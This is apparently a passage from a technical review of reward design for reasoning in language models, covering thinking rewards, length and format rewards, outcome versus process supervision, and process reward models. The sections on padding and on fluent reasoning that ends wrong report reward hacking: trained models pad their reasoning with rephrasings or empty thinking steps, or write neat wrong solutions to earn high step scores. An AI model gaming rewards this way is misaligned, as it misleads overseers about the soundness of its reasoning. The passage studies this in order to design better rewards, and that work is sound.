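where v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the quality score squeezed to lie between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer always earns 0, and a right one earns between 0.8 and 1.

The claim of invariance fails because the proof does not set the final potential to zero. Zhang and colleagues define the potential as the quality score of the text so far, provided the answer turns out to be right. They set it to zero for the bare question and add up the bonuses, which leaves the quality score of the finished answer. Grześ showed that this term must be zero for invariance to hold, but then the total bonus would have been zero too. The potential also depends on whether the answer will be right, which isn't settled while the answer is still being written.

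Two policies that are always right both earn 1 under the outcome reward. If their quality scores are 0.9 and 0.5, they earn 0.98 and 0.90 under the new reward, so the second can no longer be best. An ideal model that could always combine the best reasoning with the right answer would lose no accuracy, but a real model may have to trade accuracy for quality. For example, a policy that is always right with a quality of 0.1 earns 0.82, while one that is right 90% of the time with a quality of 0.9 earns 0.88, so training would favour the less accurate policy.

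Zhang and colleagues' experiments show no sign of this trade-off. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and five broader ones, mostly in science:

| Model | Maths: answer reward | Maths: with thinking reward | Broader: answer reward | Broader: with thinking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.5% | 35.7% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.0% | 46.0% | 27.9% | 31.1% |
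| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.4% | 24.2% | 27.9% | 31.8% |

A reward that changes the objective improved accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. The quality score also seems to measure real quality. When Qwen3-8B wrote 16 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem and the thinking reward model picked one, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 64.0%, even though the reward model was never trained to tell right answers from wrong ones.

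It is less clear how much the reasoning itself improved. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated the reasoning of the models trained with the thinking reward as better, but it used the same criteria it had used to label the reward model's training data. Having people check the reasoning traces for errors would provide better evidence.

The thinking reward can also help when every answer in a group is right. The outcome reward then provides no training signal, but quality scores usually still differ. GRPO amplifies small differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If four right answers earn 0.92, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.90, the standard deviation is only 0.01, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A tiny difference in the judge's scores then counts as much as the difference between right and wrong does in a mixed group. If the judge is biased towards a certain style, training on easy questions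 will strongly reinforce that style. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would prevent this amplification.

### Rewards for length and format

Developers also add simpler rewards based on answer length, usually to save computing time. According to *SmartThinker* (2026), most GRPO methods for efficient reasoning combine a reward for accuracy with a reward for shorter answers, in a fixed proportion.

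A length penalty can turn a shortcut into the best policy. Suppose reasoning takes 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time, while a shortcut takes 200 tokens and is right 75% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, reasoning earns 0.80 on average and the shortcut earns 0.74. If the penalty rises to 0.1, reasoning earns 0.70 and the shortcut earns 0.73. A model that maximised reward with the larger penalty would take the shortcut, and its accuracy would be 15 percentage points lower.

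A mild penalty doesn't always suppress useful thinking, though. The Sokoban network kept pacing in loops despite the penalty for each step, because the extra computation gained it more reward than the penalties took away.

Adding a length reward to the accuracy reward has another side effect in GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, the length reward alone determines the advantages, so training reinforces the shortest wrong answers. On very hard problems, where most groups contain only wrong answers, a model may learn to stop reasoning early. Multiplying the two rewards, as Zhang and colleagues do with quality, avoids this because a wrong answer then gets zero reward, however short it is.

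*SHAPE* (2026) starts from potential-based shaping and gives up invariance on purpose, on the grounds that the original objective ignores the cost of long answers. It divides the reasoning into segments and gives each one its own credit, so the bonuses don't cancel. The discount factor is lower for longer segments. The bonus is then roughly the gain in potential minus a "reasoning tax":

tax = (1 − γ) × Φ(s)

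Here the potential reflects the model's confidence that it will reach the right answer. If a segment is long enough to have a γ of 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 when the potential is 0.1 and 0.09 when the potential is 0.9. The model therefore loses little reward by exploring while it is unsure, but more by continuing to write once it is confident. However, a model that has memorised an answer is confident from the first line, so it receives the largest penalty for the reasoning that would show where the answer comes from.

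*Length Value Model* (2026) keeps the potential form and uses a prediction of the remaining length as the potential. The total bonus depends only on the question, so it can only change how credit is spread over the tokens and doesn't reward short answers in themselves. The paper recommends training the predictor beforehand and keeping it fixed, because a potential that changes along with the policy loses the standard guarantee.

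*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a typical scheme for format rewards. A right answer earns 2 and a wrong one −2, while putting the reasoning between the required tags earns 1 and failing to do so earns −1. A right answer without tags (+1) still beats a wrong answer with them (−1), so the format reward can't outweigh correctness on any single question. But when all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only by whether they used the tags, so the model learns only about presentation.

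Learning the format can make measured accuracy much higher without improving reasoning, as Qwen's gains with DeepSeek's template showed. The format reward also does not depend on what is between the tags, so Llama's placeholder, "reasoning process here", would earn the full reward.

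## Must a learner be told which steps were right?

A learner doesn't always need to be told which steps were right. It can often work out how much each step contributes from the total reward alone, and a model trained only to judge final answers can become good at finding wrong steps. But results alone can't show that a step is invalid if it leads to right answers as often as a valid one would, and in some tasks learning from results alone takes exponentially more data than learning from feedback on each step.

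### Splitting a total into step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two kinds of data for offline learning, where the learner has to use existing attempts and can't make new ones. Both kinds contain complete attempts, with every state and action. Process data includes a reward for each step, while outcome data includes only the sum of those rewards.

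Their method starts by looking for step rewards that fit the totals. Out of a set of candidate reward functions, it picks the one that minimises

sum over attempts of (step reward 1 + … + step reward T − observed total)²

where T is the number of steps. Suppose a courier takes road A or B to a depot and then road C or D to the customer. The records show totals of 0.9 for A then C, 0.6 for A then D, and 0.7 for B then C. Switching from C to D costs 0.3 after road A. If each road has its own fixed reward, the switch also costs 0.3 after road B, so B then D should earn 0.4, although no courier has tried it.

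The rewards of the individual roads remain partly unknown, since adding 0.1 to A and B and subtracting 0.1 from C and D leaves every route's total the same. This does no harm, because the best route also stays the same.

The method uses half of the attempts to fit the step rewards and attaches the fitted rewards to the other half. Any offline algorithm designed for step rewards can then learn from that second half.

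### How much the data must cover

The new policy will behave differently from the one that collected the data, so the data must include enough of the situations the new policy will meet. Jia and colleagues measure this with a coverage factor C. For each state-action pair, they divide the new policy's probability of reaching it by the old policy's. C is the largest of these ratios.

One could also compare the probabilities of whole attempts, which is far more demanding. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each. The old policy chooses at random, and the new one always takes the right option. The new policy is twice as likely to take the right option at each step, so C is 2, but it is 1,024 times as likely to get all ten steps right.

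Researchers had generally expected learning from totals to depend on the second, exponential number. Jia and colleagues prove that the first is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of any policy is at most of order

T^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

where n is the number of attempts and M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. Totals lie between 0 and 1. To keep the error the same, a learner needs twice as many attempts if C doubles and eight times as many if T doubles. Learning from step rewards also requires more data as C grows, so outcome data is harder to learn from only by some power of T.

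Errors in the fitted rewards for individual steps could cancel. If the fitted reward for an early step were 0.3 too high and the one for a later step 0.3 too low, the total would look right, but the estimate would be wrong for a policy that kept the early step and changed the later one. The proof shows that this can't happen often in states that appear frequently in the data. Different attempts reach such a state in different ways, and what follows doesn't depend on how they got there. If the error in the early steps varied a lot between attempts, the later steps couldn't cancel it every time, and the totals would no longer fit. States with highly variable errors must therefore be rare in the data, and the new policy can reach them at most C times as often.

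This argument helps much less with language models, because their attempts rarely share a state. The state includes everything the model has written so far, so two solutions that begin with different words never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the states and actions then amounts to covering whole attempts. Step rewards wouldn't solve this, because learning from them requires coverage too. The theorem still holds, but its bound can become too large to be useful.

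### Advantages work as step rewards, but Q-values may not

A learner that can make fresh attempts has another way to obtain step rewards. It can take a step, continue with some fixed policy and record how much reward it earns from then on. The average is the step's Q-value. The step's advantage is its Q-value minus the average reward that the fixed policy earns from the same state. (GRPO's advantage compares whole answers instead.)

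Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any fixed policy, even a bad one, can serve as step rewards without changing which policies are best. If an agent follows a new policy and adds up the advantages of its steps, the sum is on average

expected reward of the new policy − expected reward of the fixed policy

The second term is a constant, so the policy with the highest total advantage also earns the highest reward. This is potential-based shaping again, with the fixed policy's expected reward as the potential.

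Q-values don't have this property. In the paper's counterexample, an agent goes left or right and then chooses a good or a bad action. The agent earns a reward only for the second choice. The fixed policy goes left and always chooses the bad action.

| Route | Actual reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, bad | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
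| Right, good | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, bad | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and earns 2/3, although it could earn 1 by going left. The Q-value of going right already includes the 1/2 that the fixed policy would earn next, and the Q-value of the second step then counts that step's reward again.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general condition. Step rewards are safe if the actions that earn the highest cumulative step reward are also the best ones for the outcome, regardless of how any single step scores.

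Jia and colleagues call the use of Q-values as rewards "theoretically incorrect", and some popular methods for scoring a language model's steps rely on estimates of Q-values. But one counterexample doesn't show how often using Q-values this way goes wrong in practice.

### What the theorem leaves out

The step rewards in the theorem are shares of the total reward, whereas marking steps usually means judging each one right or wrong. In the 17 × 24 example, answers A and D both earned a total of 1, so however the totals are split, D's false lines together receive as much as A's true ones. A teacher marking the same work would give A full marks and D none, which no split could reproduce.

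*The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines process supervision as labeling each step valid or invalid, as a teacher would. Without these labels, a learner can judge a step's validity only by its effect on the results, so no number of results can reveal a false step that leaves the chance of a right answer unchanged.

Advantages have the same limitation, which is why D's false last line got so much credit in the previous section. The theorem of Jia and colleagues is therefore encouraging for anyone who wants right answers, but it doesn't show that an outcome reward can replace checking whether the steps are valid.

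### When the agent has to explore

An agent that collects its own data must decide what to try next before it knows much about the rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that learning from totals can still be efficient. To get within ε of the best possible reward, their algorithm needs a number of attempts of order

C × T³ / ε²

multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions. Here C is the coverage factor that the best possible data set would have.

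The algorithm fits the step rewards and the expected future rewards together, and favours optimistic estimates so that the agent tries promising actions. Fitting the step rewards first and then exploring may never find the best policy. In one example, the agent takes a first step, whose reward doesn't depend on what it does, and then chooses between two options. Two sets of rewards are possible:

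| | First step | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Option 2 totals 0.39 under both the true and the false rewards. If the agent starts with the false rewards, it chooses option 2 and gets exactly the total it predicted. Trying option 1 would reveal the mistake, because it earns 0.40 instead of the predicted 0.38, but the agent never tries it because 0.38 is less than 0.39. The agent loses 0.01 per attempt, and more practice doesn't remove the loss.

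Chen and colleagues also found a task that is easy with step rewards and practically impossible with totals. The agent has to guess a hidden direction in a space with d dimensions, from a list whose length grows exponentially with d. It then takes a second step, in which its action makes no difference. The average rewards depend on how similar the guess is to the hidden direction:

| Similarity | First reward | Second reward | Total |
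|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 1 (exact) | 7/9 | 0 | 7/9 |

The individual rewards show how close the agent's guess is to the right direction, and known algorithms can use them to find that direction in roughly d²/ε² attempts. When the agent sees only the total, the second reward cancels this information. Every wrong guess then earns 2/3 on average, so the agent can only try the directions one by one, and any algorithm needs exponentially many attempts.

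This limit is consistent with the positive result because no data set can cover so many first guesses well, which makes the coverage factor exponential here. It is also stronger than the exponential training time that Ran-Milo and colleagues proved for chain puzzles without easy examples, since their proof concerned one type of network and training method. The exact cancellation is contrived, but an outcome reward in mathematics has a similar defect, because it gives zero to both a nearly correct answer and nonsense.

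### The price of totals in offline data

Learning from totals also requires more data when the agent learns from existing attempts. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) consider tasks where each step earns between 0 and 1. With good coverage, learning from totals takes on the order of T⁴/ε² attempts, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The known lower limit for step rewards is of order T³/ε².

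The hard case in their proof is a chain with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the moves. They attribute the extra factor of T entirely to compressing T rewards into one number. For a 50-step task, that factor could mean about 50 times as much data, which may still be cheaper than having people label every step.

Outcomes that aren't sums can be much harder to learn from. Ren and Xie consider an outcome that is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner with n attempts falls short of the best policy by an average of at least

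¼ × (1 − n / 2^(T−1))

With 20 steps, reducing this below 1/8 takes at least 262,144 attempts, even though the coverage factor is at most 2.

Suppose a combination lock has 20 switches with two positions each, and the records list random settings and whether each one opened the lock. Nearly all the records are failures, and a failure doesn't show which switches were wrong. If the records also marked each switch as right or wrong, a single record would reveal the whole combination.

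This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, whose theorem requires a sum. A learner could treat the outcome as a reward for the last step, but the state would then have to record every earlier choice, and the coverage factor would become exponential.

Mathematical reasoning is often more like the lock than the sum, because one mistake can ruin the answer. But the worst case assumes that successes are extremely rare in the data. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time, with independent errors, succeeds in about 12% of its attempts, so its successes provide many examples of good steps. Ren and Xie also prove that learning remains practical for some outcomes that aren't sums, as long as different step rewards lead to noticeably different results.

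### Training a judge of answers to find wrong steps

A model can check a solution by reading it, instead of inferring the value of its steps from many results. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to check solutions this way without any step labels. They call the method Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS).

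The model receives a maths problem and a proposed solution divided into steps. It writes out its thoughts, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels don't affect the reward, but GRPO applies the advantage to every token, so training also shapes the thoughts and the labels. If checking the steps helps the model judge the answer, training should strengthen the checking.

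Fan and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much the thoughts must reveal about the steps. Let D be whether the answer is right, Y the true step labels, Z the thoughts, and R the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything. H is entropy and I is mutual information, both in bits.

The first part of the derivation concerns the outcome. Before writing, the model's uncertainty about the answer is H(D | R). The final verdict depends only on R and Z, so together they must tell at least as much about the answer as the verdict does. If the verdict is wrong with probability e, a result called Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty to h(e), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The thoughts must have supplied the difference:

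I(Z; D | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(e)

The second part connects the outcome to the steps. The information that the thoughts contain about Y and D together can be divided up in two ways:

I(Z; Y | R) + I(Z; D | Y, R) = I(Z; D | R) + I(Z; Y | D, R)

The last term can't be negative, and I(Z; D | Y, R) can't exceed H(D | Y, R), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the step labels are known. Rearranging and inserting the first result gives

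I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − h(e) − H(D | Y, R)

In words, the information about the steps is at least the difficulty of the verdict, minus the outcome error, minus the uncertainty that the step labels leave. The table applies this to three invented cases, all with a 10% error rate:

| Case | Difficulty | Outcome error | Uncertainty left by step labels | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
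| The model must think, and the steps nearly settle the answer | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.43 bit |
| A shortcut makes the verdict easy | 0.3 bit | 0.47 | 0.1 | None |
| The steps only loosely determine success | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.6 | None |

In the last two cases the formula gives a negative number, and mutual information is never negative, so the inequality guarantees nothing.

Even a positive guarantee does not ensure that a model finds the faulty step. If wrong answers always come from wrong steps, then "the answer is wrong" implies that at least one step is invalid. A thought containing only that verdict therefore carries information about the steps, and could satisfy the inequality without locating the error. A model could also reach the verdict by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without reading the steps closely. Experiments are needed to determine whether TIPS teaches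 a model to find errors.

Trace errors make the method less reliable. A judge that notices both mistakes in answer D might conclude that 408 is wrong and lose the reward. The more often right answers have invalid steps, the less certain the outcome is given the step labels, and the smaller the guarantee.

### How well the judge finds errors

The main test was ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there isn't one. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. After training on only 3,200 solutions, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B improved from 60.3 to 85.2, and the instruction-tuned version improved from 63.8 to 77.7. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 78.3, and Claude 4.7 Opus, without special training for the task, scored 79.3.

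The written thoughts were essential. When the instruction-tuned model output labels without thinking first, it started at 47.5 and gained only 0.7 points. Two earlier methods that learn step scores from final results without written reasoning reached 45.3 and 41.5, despite using about 60 times as many solutions.

People also checked 60 judgements by the instruction-tuned version. It located the first error correctly in 47 cases and explained it properly in 38 of those 47. In the other nine, about one in five, it found the right step but gave a faulty explanation, which is the same defect as a right answer with bad reasoning.

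The gains were smaller for agents that use tools or search for information. On AgentProcessBench, the share of attempts in which the judge correctly identified the first error rose by 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points for the three models tested, and none ended above 50%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the steps and the outcome are less closely connected in these tasks. An agent may fail because it never looked for a piece of evidence, even if every step it took was reasonable.

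The shortcut problem also appeared in practice. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at judging final answers, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. A version that had first learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved at both tasks and stayed good at them. As in the weak-supervision experiments, the same kind of reward worked better when the model already had good reasoning habits.

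### A better judge isn't a better solver

TIPS hardly changed the models' ability to solve problems themselves. Fan and colleagues compared it with ordinary RLVR, using the same instruction-tuned model and rewarding it for solving maths problems correctly:

| Training | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | ProcessBench (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 36.4% | 63.8 |
| Rewarded for solving problems | 55.8% | 33.3% | 62.8 |
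| Rewarded for judging answers (TIPS) | 53.3% | 31.8% | 77.7 |

The small differences on the two competitions could be due to chance, but the difference on ProcessBench is large. Both kinds of training rewarded only a correct final output, but the model got better at finding wrong steps only when it practiced judging solutions. A developer who wants a model to check reasoning may therefore have to train it to do so, since training it to solve problems may not teach it this.

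The improved judge was also only slightly better at picking right answers. When choosing among eight solutions to each problem, the thinking version averaged 73.3% across five maths benchmarks, compared with 72.8% before TIPS and 67.8% for a majority vote. The judge was evidently already good enough for most of these choices before TIPS, and being able to locate errors helps little when the aim is only to pick a solution with the right answer.

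## Do process reward models produce sounder reasoning in practice?

Process reward models can help a language model reach more right answers, but there is little evidence that training on their scores for each step makes its reasoning sounder. Most experiments measured only final answers. Models have also learned to get high step scores by padding their reasoning, or by writing fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. In the newest designs, checking the final answer therefore takes priority over the step scores.

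A process reward model is usually a language model that reads a solution and estimates, after each step, the probability that the step is good. Developers train it on a large collection of labeled steps, and what "good" means depends on where the labels come from.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to get step labels is to have people write them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) asked people to label each step of a model's solutions to MATH problems. A step was positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To save labour, the labellers stopped at the first negative step and mostly saw solutions that the current process model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. PRM800K therefore probably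 contains few trace errors.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels reasoning steps without human annotators. It uses a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a probability by random sampling. A second model continues the solution from each step eight times. The "hard" label marks the step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and the "soft" label is the share of continuations that do.

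Both labels measure whether a step is promising, not whether it is correct. Answer D to 17 × 24 began with the false line "17 × 25 = 435". Suppose that a tenth of all continuations from that line still reach 408, by correcting the mistake or by making another that cancels it. The chance that the hard label calls the line good then depends on how many continuations there are:

| Continuations | Chance that the false line counts as good |
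|---|---|
| 4 | 34% |
| 8 | 57% |
| 64 | 99.9% |

A correct step can also get a bad label, which happens when all eight continuations from it fail. If the rest of the solution is so hard that the second model completes it only 5% of the time, all eight fail 66% of the time.

*Math-Shepherd* checked its labelling method against 160 GSM8K steps labelled by hand. With four continuations, the hard labels matched the hand labels 86% of the time. The match got worse with more continuations, which the paper attributes to wrong steps being counted as good. Soft labels moved closer to the hand labels, but reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

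A stronger model can also supply the labels. Lightman and colleagues used their largest process reward model to label steps for smaller ones, which was cheap but passed on the large model's errors. In one example problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The large model accepted a step that counted five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob can return either of his two balls of the colour he received.

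Programming allows a more objective check. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes PRLCoder, a method that labels individual lines of code by compiling the program and running tests.

### Choosing among solutions

The best-known result for process reward models comes from choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues had a model built on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Their process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. The highest-scoring solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and both did much worse than the process reward model.

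The process model also won on exams published after the base model's training data was collected, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

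The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the kind of label wasn't the only difference between them. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions, with labels from the large process model. Step labels still gave the best results at every amount of data. Labels for whole solutions worked better when the large model had to approve every step than when only the final answer had to be right, probably because checking only the answer lets through solutions with errors in their steps.

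Lightman and colleagues used the process reward model's scores only to choose among solutions, and deliberately left training the solver on those scores for later. They graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. When the solver is fixed, a flaw in the reward model does limited harm, since it matters only if one of the existing solutions happens to get a high score because of it. Training the solver on the scores makes such solutions more common.

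### Small gains from training

*Math-Shepherd* did train solvers. It used PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and gave a reward after every step. The comparison was with a single reward at the end from an outcome reward model:

| Solver and benchmark | Before | Outcome reward model | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
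| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

Step rewards raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points, but nobody checked whether the trained models' steps were valid. The process model also became less useful for choosing among solutions from the solver it had trained. Before training, using it to select Mistral's solutions to MATH problems gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, it gave 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for the vote. The researchers think their reward model wasn't good enough to supervise the stronger solver.

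### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) attribute such small gains to what the step rewards measured. In *Rewarding Progress*, they reward each step according to how much it changes the chance of a right answer, as estimated by a separate "prover" model. They show that if the solver made these estimates itself, the average update would be the same as with an outcome reward alone.

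The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the solver several attempts and count a success if any of them is right. Suppose the solver succeeds 20% of the time after a good step and 5% of the time after a bad one:

| Attempts | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 |
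| 4 | 59% | 19% | 40 |
| 32 | 99.9% | 81% | 19 |
| 128 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The two steps are easiest to tell apart when the prover gets four attempts. With 128 attempts, it almost always recovers from the bad step, so the two steps look equally good.

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, adding a reward for progress to the outcome reward. Accuracy rose by 11% and 15% respectively, over 7% more than with the outcome reward alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The trained 2-billion-parameter model also solved some problems that it had failed in 256 attempts before training. The best prover for both solvers was the 2-billion-parameter model as it was before reinforcement learning, and both solvers soon became stronger than this prover.

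But a step can make progress toward the right answer without being valid. Setlur and colleagues reject the usual view that step rewards should measure mathematical correctness, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to discovering an answer. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is more right answers, which is all they measured. Progress rewards also depend on finding a suitable prover, as Prakash and Buvanesh found with their star-shaped graphs.

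### Step rewards without step labels

A process reward can also come from a model trained only to judge final answers. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) calls this an implicit process reward model. It compares the probabilities that two language models give to the same step:

step reward = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The reference model stays fixed, and β sets the scale of the rewards. The step rewards add up to a score for the answer, which training raises for right answers and lowers for wrong ones. Suppose β is 1 and a solution has two steps. If the trained model assigns the first step twice the probability that the reference model does, and the second step a quarter, the rewards are +0.69 and −1.39. The total of −0.69 predicts a wrong answer, and the negative reward marks the second step as the source of the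 error.

Adding step-level data to the training of these reward models did not improve their results in tests of choosing among solutions to MATH problems. Perhaps the final answers already contained the useful information. But a test that grades only the chosen solution's answer may also miss an improvement in finding bad steps.

PRIME (2025) uses implicit rewards to train a solver. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME learns step rewards from outcome labels during training and combines them with the outcome reward. This removes the need for human labels and for sampling continuations. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), PRIME works only where outcomes are simply right or wrong. Like other methods that learn only from final answers, it can't detect a false step that doesn't affect the result.

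### Padding

Trained models have earned step rewards in several ways without solving the problem. Setlur and colleagues tried rewarding each step by a strong prover's chance of solving the problem from there, instead of by the change in that chance. The solvers learned only to rephrase the question. If the prover succeeds 95% of the time from anywhere, each rephrasing earns 0.95, so ten of them earn 9.5. Rewarding the change would give them nothing, because the chance stays at 95%.

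Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a similar problem with a process reward model trained on PRM800K. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. The table shows one of their training examples, a solution that begins with three steps of general thinking and then goes wrong. PURE is their proposed alternative:

| Step | Score | Credit by summing | Credit with PURE |
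|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first mistake) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (worst step) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The scores are sensible, since the process model gave negative scores to the wrong steps. But summing them makes the thinking steps more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely, so the solver learned to write thoughts without ever solving anything.

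PURE rates a solution by its lowest-scoring step, as people often do when they use a process model to choose among solutions. The lowest score here is −0.70. Ten more thinking steps with scores of 0.9 would raise the sum of the scores from 2.54 to 11.54 but leave the minimum unchanged. The strict form of PURE gives −0.70 to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to those after it. The table uses a softer version, which multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r), so that low scores count for more, and then gives each step the sum of the weighted scores from that step onwards.

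Training collapsed almost immediately when the step scores were summed. With PURE, training on step scores alone made Qwen models about as accurate as training on final-answer checks did, in 30% as many training steps. The best model, which was also trained with final-answer checks on a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks.

Using the minimum step reward doesn't remove every loophole. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so this reward doesn't encourage more steps than necessary, and Cheng and colleagues also saw models that wrote a single step or none. Some long, highly repetitive texts passed the answer check, and these could make training collapse within five updates.

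### Fluent reasoning that ends wrong

A model can earn high scores from a process reward model for wrong solutions even without padding them. One experiment in *VeriGate* replaced the answer check with the product of the step scores. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way scored 14.2% on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% after ordinary GRPO. Its step scores rose quickly while its answers barely improved. Wrong solutions with high step scores tended to be long and neatly organised, with headings such as "Identify the given shapes and their relationships". The drop was much smaller for a model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 61.0%, compared with 61.7% after ordinary GRPO.

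Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. Guo and colleagues gave three reasons in their account of DeepSeek-R1. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, they expected a learned process reward to lead to reward hacking, and retraining the reward model to prevent this would take more resources and complicate training. They still considered process reward models good for ranking finished answers.

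Later work has weakened some of these practical objections. Reward hacking is the most serious one for anyone who wants sound reasoning, because the text that fools the reward model looks like good reasoning.

### Letting the answer decide

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, try to stop fluent wrong answers from earning a bonus. Their method, PROGRS, adds a score for the steps to the usual advantage for the answer. Before doing so, it subtracts the average step score of the wrong answers in the group from each wrong answer. Right answers keep their original scores:

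| Answer | Step score | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.1 |

In a real example, a model had to maximise an expression in four variables. It assumed all four were equal and got 3/4, although the true maximum is about 0.81. The solution was tidy and earned a step score of 0.736. Other wrong answers in the group averaged 0.643, so centring reduced the solution's bonus to 0.093.

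The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 8 answers per problem. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that rewarded only the answer:

| Benchmark | DAPO, 8 answers | DAPO, 16 answers | PROGRS | PROGRS without centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 68.4% | 69.7% | 74.9% | 67.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 48.8% | 52.0% | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| MinervaMath | 14.6% | 18.8% | 22.1% | 20.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.3% | 32.0% | 35.1% | 30.8% |

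Centring clearly matters, but perhaps not for the reason Rezaei Ravari and colleagues give. The method subtracts a number only from wrong answers, which amounts to an extra penalty for being wrong. Their claim that centring leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces noise would be true if the method subtracted the same number from every answer. In the invented example above, centring raises the average lead of right answers over wrong ones from 0.1 to 0.8. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger reward for the answer rather than from better judgement of the steps.

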